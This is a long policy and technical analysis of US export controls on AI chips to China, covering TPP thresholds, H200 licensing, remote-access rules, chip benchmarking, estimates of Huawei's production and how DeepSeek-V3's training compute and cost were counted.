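A chip can process all the tokens in a user's prompt together, so it doesn't have to read the weights again for each one, as it does when generating a reply. A 4,000-token prompt takes about 560 trillion operations. At peak speed, the H100 does these in 0.28 seconds and the H20 in 1.9 seconds. Training also processes many tokens together, so the H20 is a poor chip for training large models.

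Most companies serve many users at once, reading the weights once to produce a token for each of them. Above about 44 simultaneous conversations, the H20's arithmetic takes longer than the H100's memory reading, so the H100 is faster. However, each conversation also occupies memory. With the 70 GB of weights loaded, a single H100 has 10 GB left and an H20 has 26 GB. If each conversation takes half a gigabyte, the H100 has room for only 20, fewer than it needs to outperform the H20. An operator can solve this by spreading the model over several chips, which makes the interconnect important again.

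TPP does not measure memory bandwidth. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 reads its memory 43% faster and can generate answers for a single user faster by the same proportion. These figures are theoretical peaks, and chips differ in how much of their peak they reach in practice.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2024, American officials extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the change appears designed to close loopholes. But it covered only memory sold separately, so China could still buy an H20 with 96 GB of the same memory attached.

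In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Three months later, the government agreed to grant licences. The chip had not changed, so its specifications cannot explain the reversal.

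President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia and AMD could sell China the much faster H200 and MI325X in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news site JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s still need a licence for China, but officials now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

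Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the limits correspond roughly to the H200 and the MI325X. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the limit on total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, is well above both limits. The rule includes no explanation of why a chip with a TPP of 20,900 should be safer to sell than one with 21,100, and it refers to the eligible chips as the H200 "and its equivalents".

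As a measurement, though, the January rule is better than its predecessors. A chip must be below both limits to qualify, so a designer cannot reduce one specification and exceed the limit on the other, as Nvidia did with the A800. The definition of memory bandwidth also covers all connections to memory that the manufacturer hasn't counted as interconnect, which stops anyone from leaving a fast connection out of both totals. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but exporters have to report it.

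Two other conditions make it pointless to design a chip specially for China. The model must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the exporter must show that the total TPP it ships to China and Macau in that model will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers since the model's launch. The exporter therefore cannot ship a model to China or Macau if it has shipped none to American customers.

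### The cap and the laboratory test

The number of chips the cap allows depends on past American sales. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from the think tank IAPS, puts the initial limit at about 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, rising at first by about 150,000 each quarter. IAPS equates 900,000 with about two years of Chinese chip production, though the estimates it cites, 227,400 to 606,400 H200-equivalent chips a year, imply a range of one and a half to four years. On any of these figures, a rule that limits the speed of each chip would still allow the export of a very large amount of computing power.

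Before export, an independent American laboratory has to confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter has declared. The laboratory may test a sample that it picks from each batch, which is reasonable because chips of one model share a design. Testing also brings the chips into the United States, where the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that chips made abroad would presumably incur the tariff when they arrive for testing.

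The rule requires independent testing for the figures that were already the easiest to verify, but relies mainly on the companies' word for the other conditions, which are much harder to check. The exporter certifies that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer will keep military users from renting the chips. IAPS argues that the bureau has no reliable way to verify the claims about supply, and almost no leverage over the buyer once the chips are in China.

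### Chips approved and chips delivered

By 11 May 2026, the bureau had granted 21 applications covering 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records cited in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, and Tencent for all 150,000. All these chips were within the same two limits, so officials must have used other criteria to choose among the applications.

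Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants the country's companies to buy domestic chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* also describes Chinese officials' worries about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that pass through American territory. If officials do have these worries, the arrangement for testing and taxing the chips made them harder to sell.

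In August, China began allowing imports of H200s under its own licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had to keep most of their US-approved quota outside mainland China. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, it announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

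Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion. IAPS's estimate of the fee implies a price of about $30,000 per chip, so those sales would cover only 80,000 chips. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the waiting chips as sold, or the report is wrong. Either way, the American thresholds are weak evidence of how many chips China obtained in 2026.

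### Adding up rented computing power

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. In November 2026, the US government extended the controls to this kind of remote access. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government and questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for every part of the rule.

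The new threshold applies to the combined TPP of a group of chips instead of the TPP of a single chip. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,830, so the threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, which agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is a strict limit for training, because 758 H100s at 40% utilisation would take more than a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for the most advanced models.

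The threshold is less well suited to inference. It corresponds to 758 chips for both the H100 and the H200, although the H200 can generate answers considerably faster, because the new total leaves out memory bandwidth, which the January rule included. Capacity in different data centres counts together only if the centres are linked and share work. That makes sense for training, where chips must keep exchanging results, but a company answering separate users' questions could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold.

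Compliance also depends on facts that are not in a chip's data sheet. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, and that exporters must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that providers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Báo Quảng Ninh reports that the day after the rule came into force, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he saw no need yet for further limits on exports of older Nvidia chips.

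### Are specifications good thresholds?

The case for using chip specifications as export thresholds is mostly practical. Specifications are available before a sale, a laboratory can check them, and they leave little to dispute. In the conflict over Fable 5, the government and Anthropic disagreed even about the evidence. People disagree just as strongly about selling the H200 to China, but they don't dispute its total processing performance (TPP).

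Exact thresholds also let a manufacturer see what to change to make a chip legal to export. The A800 and the H20 were both legal, and Nvidia kept the performance that the rule in force at the time didn't measure or didn't limit. A vaguer standard, such as a ban on chips "useful for advanced AI", would be harder to design around, but companies would not know in advance what they could sell. Some companies that commented on the 2022 rule already feared that confused exporters would block legitimate trade as a precaution. The January rule is better because it keeps exact limits but removes the reward for designing a chip to fit them.

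Defenders of the controls reply that a control can slow a country down without stopping it. This argument is convincing for training on the H20. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and 10,000 H20s would need 196. A Chinese developer could buy almost seven times as many chips instead, but it would also have to pay for the buildings and electricity to run them. The argument is much weaker for the H800, which kept its full arithmetic speed and lost only interconnect bandwidth, which good software could partly make up for. Chip specifications cannot show whether such delays widened the gap between Chinese and American models.

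Chip specifications cannot determine where an export limit should be. Kessler defended the H200 sales in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, arguing that they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". IAPS thinks they would speed up China's military modernisation. Both may be right, so whether to allow the sales depends on how one weighs commercial influence against military risk. The government changed its policy on that trade-off, but not its estimate of what the chips could do, when it raised the performance limit for sales it would consider from 4,800 to 21,000.

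Case-by-case review lets officials consider the buyer as well as the chip, but it gives up much of the certainty that made specifications attractive. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed licence conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested changes. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the department adopted any of them. The department says consulting applicants about conditions is normal practice. Even so, a buyer can try to negotiate licence conditions but not a chip's TPP.

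## Measured chip performance and estimates of national computing power

Total processing performance, the figure in the export rules, measures a chip's speed as if it never had to wait for memory, other chips or software. To find out how fast a chip runs an AI model, somebody has to time it. To estimate a country's computing power, analysts also need to know how many chips it makes or buys, which they mostly have to infer for China.

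### Timing a fixed piece of work

The industry's standard test is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that the consortium MLCommons maintains. In the training tests, all entrants train the same model on the same data until it reaches a set quality, and the result is the time this takes. The quality target matters because raw speed is easy to inflate. Suppose an engineer changes the settings so that the chips process 20% more text per second, but the model then needs 30% more text to reach the target. Training would take 1.3/1.2 ≈ 1.08 times as long, despite the higher speed.

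In the inference tests, entrants run a trained model and measure how many requests their system answers per second. The answers must be almost as accurate as those of a reference version, which stops entrants from rounding the weights so crudely that the model gets worse. Some tests also set a time limit for each answer.

MLCommons publishes several rounds of benchmark results a year. Nvidia, Google, AMD and many server makers take part, but entry is voluntary, and a company that expects a poor result can stay out. Huawei did not enter the 2025 rounds. Entrants know the models in advance and tune their software for them. This is legitimate, since large customers tune their software too, but the results therefore show the performance a manufacturer's engineers can achieve, which may be better than a typical buyer gets.

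InferenceX, a newer benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how fast chips serve current models. The firm's *InferenceX Articles* gives an example in which real speed falls far below what the data sheet implies. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips can read 64,000 GB per second from memory, and the model GLM-5 needs to read about 21 GB per token, so in theory a single user could get up to 3,047 tokens per second. In practice, the chips "come nowhere close" because they lose time starting and synchronising many small programs for every token.

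Software can matter more than a new generation of hardware. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which the same rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports tests of a new Chinese model from the day of its release and describes significant improvements over the following weeks. A report of measured speed should therefore give the date and software version as well as the chip.

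### How a chip with a lower peak can finish first

*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the H100 reaches 700 to 750 trillion operations per second in tests of matrix multiplication alone, or 70 to 75% of its peak. Utilisation is usually lower when training a whole model, because some steps leave the arithmetic units idle.

If a training run takes C operations on N chips with peak speed P and utilisation u, the time is

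t = C / (N × P × u).

Suppose that chip A has a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and reaches 30% utilisation, while chip B has a peak of 750 trillion and reaches 50%. For a run of 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 chips, A takes 3.9 days and B takes 3.1 days, so B finishes first although its peak is a quarter lower. If better software then raises A's utilisation to 45%, A needs 2.6 days and finishes first on the same hardware. This is one reason for export rules to use peak speed despite its faults, since under a limit on measured speed, a software update could make a chip illegal to export.

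Utilisation can also fall to zero. DeepSeek reportedly could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software.

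### What Huawei counted

Even peak speed depends on what the manufacturer counts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Huawei's Ascend 910 of 2019, which the Taiwanese company TSMC made, with the Ascend 910B of 2022, which SMIC made in China after American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC. The stated peak of the best version of the chip rose from 320 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. CSET attributes 40 of the extra 80 trillion to a faster clock and 20 to a second vector unit in each core, which handles simpler operations alongside the matrix multiplications.

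The remaining 20 trillion came from a change in what Huawei counted. It had counted only the matrix units' operations for the Ascend 910, but it added the vector units' operations for the 910B. The 910's peak would have been 340 trillion by the new method, so the improvement was 18% instead of 25%.

A footnote in CSET's analysis makes the change seem less misleading. Huawei probably left the vector units out of the earlier figure because programmers could not use them for machine learning on that chip. If so, the last 20 trillion were new to users, even though similar circuits had existed before.

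CSET could also check Huawei's figures against each other. The documents listed the same number of cores and the same clock speed for two versions of the 910B, but different peak speeds. The faster version's stated peak of 313 trillion operations per second matches 8,704 operations per core per cycle times 20 cores at a clock speed of 1.8 GHz, so the listed 1.65 GHz was probably a mistake. Such checks can't show how fast the chip runs a real model. The Ascend 910 had roughly matched Nvidia's A100 on paper, but CSET notes that it fell short in practice.

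### The 60% figure

In early 2025, reports began to circulate that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, had reached 60% of the H100's inference performance in tests. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* traces the figure through two technology sites to AGI Hunt, a Chinese outlet, which credited tests by DeepSeek's researchers. Qi's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* relies on AGI Hunt's WeChat article but gives the figure as "up to 60 percent", which could mean the best of several results.

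The method behind DeepSeek's reported 60% figure for the Ascend 910C is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* gives no model, number format or number of simultaneous users, and XPU.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* says the DeepSeek reports have since been deleted. Yuchen Jin's affiliation is also unclear. Tom's Hardware quotes him on the weaknesses of Chinese chips and introduces him as being from DeepSeek, but its *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* lists him among "AI industry figures".

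The missing settings could change the result substantially. According to Blablová and Rahman's specifications, the 910C has 76% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed and about 97% of its memory bandwidth. If arithmetic limited the test, a 60% result means the 910C achieved about four fifths of the H100's utilisation (0.60/0.76). If memory limited it, the 910C used its bandwidth less than two thirds as well as the H100 did. The H100 can also double its speed by using 8-bit numbers, which the 910C cannot do. If the test used 16 bits and arithmetic was the limit, switching the H100 to 8 bits could reduce the 60% to about 30%.

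Later writers nevertheless treated the figure as a fixed property of the chip. TrendForce (2025) reported in April that the 910C achieved 60 to 70% of the H100's performance and had a peak of 320 trillion operations per second, which is CSET's figure for the 2019 chip. These two claims are inconsistent for workloads limited by arithmetic speed, because 60% of even the H100's measured speed is at least 420 trillion operations per second.

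Blablová and Rahman made a different mistake. They multiplied the H100's theoretical peak by 60% and concluded that the 910C reaches about 593 trillion operations per second, or 80% of its own peak. But the 60% comes from an inference test, which compares the speeds the two chips achieve, so they should have applied it to the H100's measured 700 to 750 trillion. That gives 420 to 450 trillion, or 56 to 60% of the 910C's peak. Even this estimate assumes that the ratio for inference also holds for matrix multiplication. Their 80% figure would also mean that Huawei's chip has a higher utilisation than Nvidia's, which is hard to believe given that they describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented.

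McGuire brought the figure into the debate about the H200 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations that opposes the sales. He first uses it to support a claim about training, writing that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100 but omitting that the test was of inference. He then writes that the H100 is "60 percent better" than the 910C. This does not follow, because if the 910C scores 60 and the H100 scores 100, the H100 is 100/60 − 1 = 67% better. In an appendix, he makes the comparison with the H200 instead, a chip that the original reports do not mention and that reads its memory faster than the H100 does.

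These slips do not help McGuire's argument. An advantage of 67% would have supported it more strongly than one of 60%, and the H200 should beat the 910C by more than the H100 does. An inference test without a published method cannot support his claim about training, and readers could not tell that the paper relied on one. The claim may well be right, but DeepSeek's failed runs are better evidence for it.

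Better measurements are beginning to appear, including SemiAnalysis's tests of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR, published in October 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one Nvidia B300 has about the inference capacity of three to five Ascend chips, but warns that the Nvidia figures come from an InferenceX test that used faster settings, shorter prompts and software optimised for Nvidia. The data sheets allow a wider range, since the B300 has almost seven times the peak 4-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only twice its memory bandwidth.

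### A strong system made of weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, whereas Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips, each about three times as fast. The Huawei system therefore has about 1.8 times the peak speed of Nvidia's. According to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*, it also has 3.6 times the memory and more than twice the total memory bandwidth.

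Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, almost four times as much as Nvidia's system, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that its computation per watt is 2.6 times lower than that of Nvidia's system, but they note that this matters less in China because power is abundant there.

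Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow have published a test in which CloudMatrix ran DeepSeek's R1 model faster than systems with Nvidia's H800 or H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. This is consistent with the 60% figure, because that comparison was between chips, while Huawei tested a large system with its own software on one model. Because the result comes from the manufacturer, other companies would have to repeat it before it was good evidence of performance in ordinary use.

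TechRadar reports, second-hand and from unnamed sources, that CloudMatrix influenced the American decision to allow H200 sales. If so, officials may have given too much weight to one system's performance and too little to how many Huawei can build. Even 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, an optimistic figure for a year's production, would be enough for only about 2,080 CloudMatrix systems. McGuire calculates that, on his most generous assumptions, Huawei will make fewer than 5,000 of these systems and about 600 of their larger successor by 2027, while Nvidia will make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

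A company can still train a large model in a country with little total computing power. At 40% utilisation, 30 CloudMatrix systems would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. They contain 11,520 chips, a tiny part of Huawei's yearly output. Huawei's software may not allow 40% utilisation at that scale, but a shortage of chips would not stop DeepSeek or another developer that had priority access to them. National totals are more relevant to how many such projects a country can run at once and how many users it can serve.

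### Counting chips

To estimate a company's output of computing power, analysts multiply the number of each type of chip by its speed, usually expressed relative to Nvidia's H100, and add the results. The speeds are on data sheets, but Huawei does not publish its production, and estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Estimate for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
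| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | 200,000 | AI chips made in China |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 200,000 to 300,000 | Finished Huawei chips |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | Huawei AI chips |
| McGuire | 400,000, or 800,000 on aggressive assumptions | Ascend 910Cs |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by XPU.pub | 800,000 | Huawei AI processors shipped |
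| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend chips of all types |

Estimates differ partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but far fewer finished chips, because each 910C needs two dies and high-bandwidth memory, which was scarce. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. These dies belong in an estimate of what Huawei can sell, but not in one of what Chinese factories can make.

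The yield, or share of dies that work, is also unknown. TechPowerUp, citing the Financial Times, reports that it doubled from 20% to 40% within a year. This would double the number of working dies from the same number of wafers.

Memory is the hardest part to trace. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes a supply chain in which intermediaries packaged Samsung's memory with cheap logic dies so that the shipments technically complied with the rules. Notebookcheck adds that Huawei is reportedly removing memory from products whose makers had attached it loosely so that it could be taken off. Neither trade statistics nor production plans would reveal these memory chips.

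The errors matter less for the comparison with Nvidia. On McGuire's figures, Huawei produced under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 if it made 400,000 chips, and about 5% if it made 800,000. He had called the higher number "very aggressive", but Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made that many. McGuire therefore probably underestimated Huawei's production by a factor of two, but was still right that it was a small fraction of Nvidia's.

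But Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's does not measure China's computing power relative to America's, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, both countries have other chip makers, and Chinese companies use many American chips. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally. If all of those Nvidia chips had been H20s, they would have equalled about 150,000 H100s by peak speed, or 1.2 million by memory bandwidth. Huawei's chips would have added the equivalent of 76,000 H100s by peak speed, or 96,000 by memory bandwidth. On these assumptions, the same chips gave China new computing power equal to about 230,000 H100s by the first measure and about 1.3 million by the second. The lower figure is more relevant to training and the higher one to generating answers.

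### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

Epoch AI's 2026 study uses Huawei's published plans to estimate that the company will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. About 1.07 million of Huawei's chips are Ascend 950s, each with half the peak speed of an H100, and 430,000 are 910Cs, each with just under 0.8 times the speed of an H100. Together they provide the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia. At the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share rises only to 6%.

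The Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C it replaces. McGuire took this as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Epoch AI's explanation is similar, but it also shows why the smaller chip may be a sensible choice. Huawei reduced each die from about 665 to 400 mm². If defects are spread evenly, the share of dies without one falls exponentially with area. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, as in Epoch AI's example, about 18% would work at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm². A wafer would then produce about 3.3 times as many working dies and more than twice the total computing power, a gain that comparing each company's best chip does not measure.

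Memory is the main bottleneck in Epoch AI's model. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 export controls, but the stockpile should run out in 2026. Chinese-made stacks are enough for only 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Huawei can probably buy in China.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Nvidia would produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI splits this gap into two factors: Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power for each gigabyte. By 2028, it expects the memory gap to shrink to a factor of 11 and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to a factor of 9, for a total gap of about 100. If Huawei also received ten times as much smuggled memory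 as Chinese memory that year, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The individual numbers are much less certain than the overall conclusion. The 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese memory assumes that memory production reaches the forecast level only at the end of each year and that a finished chip appears five months after work on its memory begins. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The smuggling estimate is based on unusual revenue at two distributors and an assumed price per gigabyte, and Epoch AI itself calls it highly speculative.

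The direction of the trend also depends on the number format used to measure performance. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote in an article published by Epoch AI that Chinese hardware was closing the gap with US hardware, from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. A year later, Epoch AI put the gap at almost sevenfold and expected it to reach 17.5-fold by 2027. In the meantime, Nvidia had released faster chips and Huawei a slower one. But the earlier figure was for 16-bit numbers and the later one for 4-bit numbers, which recent Nvidia chips process especially fast. Some of the widening is therefore due to a change of measure, like the 20 trillion operations that CSET found in Huawei's specifications.

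### Are the controls working or building a competitor?

McGuire concludes that the controls are working. Huawei cannot use TSMC's best factories, has too little memory, and relies on a Chinese manufacturer that lacks the most advanced equipment. Epoch AI agrees that the controls have made progress harder, slower and more expensive. The best evidence may be that Chinese developers, who have tried both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

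Others think the controls are the reason Huawei has become a serious competitor in AI chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* calls the blockade a catalyst for Chinese chips. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment for its own factories and wants to make its own memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek designed its V4 model partly for Huawei's chips. A team led by Huawei also claims to have post-trained DeepSeek's largest models on 910Cs, which is a much smaller job than training a model from scratch. If more developers work on Huawei's chips, they will find faults that Huawei can fix, which is how Nvidia's software became so good.

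Both accounts can be true, because different controls affect Huawei in opposite ways. Limits on manufacturing equipment and memory restrict what it can make, while limits on Nvidia's exports bring it customers. Selling H200s to China would not ease the limits on Huawei's production, and it would not take many sales from Huawei as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes. It would mainly give China more computing power. By May 2026, American officials had approved roughly 880,000 chips for China. Had they all arrived, their combined peak speed would have matched that of Huawei's entire estimated output for the year.

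The better argument for selling H200s to China is that the sales could slow the development of Huawei's software. A developer with enough H200s has little reason to spend months making a model run well on an Ascend chip, so Huawei would learn less from its customers. This might slow Huawei more in 2030 than it does now. Production estimates cannot measure this effect, so supporters of the sales would need other evidence, such as how many new models Chinese developers train on Huawei's chips.

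The estimates for 2025 and 2026 are also a poor test of the equipment and memory controls, because Huawei was still using TSMC dies and foreign memory. Output in 2027 should be more informative, since most of the stockpile will be gone. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output that year to be around 1% of Nvidia's if it uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. A much higher figure could mean that Chinese production of this memory or smuggling had grown faster than expected, or that Huawei was making more chips with slower memory. Analysts would have to open the chips to determine which explanation was correct.

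## Counting the computation used to train a model

A country's stock of chips limits how many large models its companies can train, but laws on advanced AI mostly depend on the number of operations used to train one model. Developers and analysts have to calculate this number, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips used and how long they ran.

### Two counts of the same run

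The calculation from the model's size is

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a good example because its developer published figures for both methods. It is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. According to DeepSeek (2024), the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. Using all 671 billion weights by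 mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

The factor of 6 is an approximation, and other conventions give slightly different totals. *How DeepSeek Did It* estimates 250 billion operations per training token, compared with 222 billion from the formula, for a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed formula and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest total is less than 30% above the lowest.

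The other method multiplies the chips' running time by their peak speed and their utilisation. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The two methods agree if utilisation was 33%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 33% comes from dividing one count by the other. Outsiders can only check whether 33% is plausible. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for the main stage of training on H800s, so 33% is plausible but near the top of the range.

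### The same run at 17, 23 or 35% utilisation

The utilisation figure also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. A FLOP count, unlike the export rules' total processing performance, doesn't depend on bit length, so the count from the model's size stays the same. But the chip's peak speed doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the training.

The table uses only the 2.664 million chip-hours it took to process the 14.8 trillion tokens. SXM and PCIe are two versions of the H800.

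| Peak used for comparison | Trillion operations per second | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, SXM version | 989 | 35% |
| 8-bit, PCIe version | 1,513 | 23% |
| 8-bit, SXM version | 1,979 | 17% |

Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek used the PCIe version and reported 23%, while The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* assumes the SXM version. Neither version's 8-bit peak is quite the right comparison, because developers convert only part of the work to 8 bits and gain less than a factor of two, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out.

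These differences matter when an analyst knows the chip-hours but not the model's size. If the analyst assumes 35% utilisation, the 16-bit peak gives the correct 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the 8-bit peak gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. StorageReview lists the H800's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the speed without the sparsity shortcut. Using that figure gives 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the model appear to exceed the European threshold.

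### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek also multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to report a training cost of $5.576 million. The Next Platform did not know whether $2 was the going rate in China. The same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

The larger problem is that people misunderstood what the figure covers. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which test how much each design choice helps, so it leaves out the failed attempts the company learned from. It also leaves out the cost of developing the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to train V3.

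Denain and Wu estimate how large such omissions are at three other companies. The final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% of spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. If V3's run was a similar share of DeepSeek's spending, the total would have been $25 million to $58 million, or more if the company trained other models for release in the same period. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with the hedge fund High-Flyer. The 2,048 chips used for V3 would be 4% of that number.

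The reported figure could still be correct. Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Given the low utilisation, it was more puzzled that the run had cost so much, which it attributed to the difficulty of moving data between the experts on different chips.

In the debate about export controls in early 2025, some people took the low cost as evidence that the controls had failed, while others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding chips it should not have had. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his January essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost fit an existing trend of falling costs and that the controls had become more important. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) still cites DeepSeek's next model, R1, as evidence that restricting chips does not reliably limit what a country can build.

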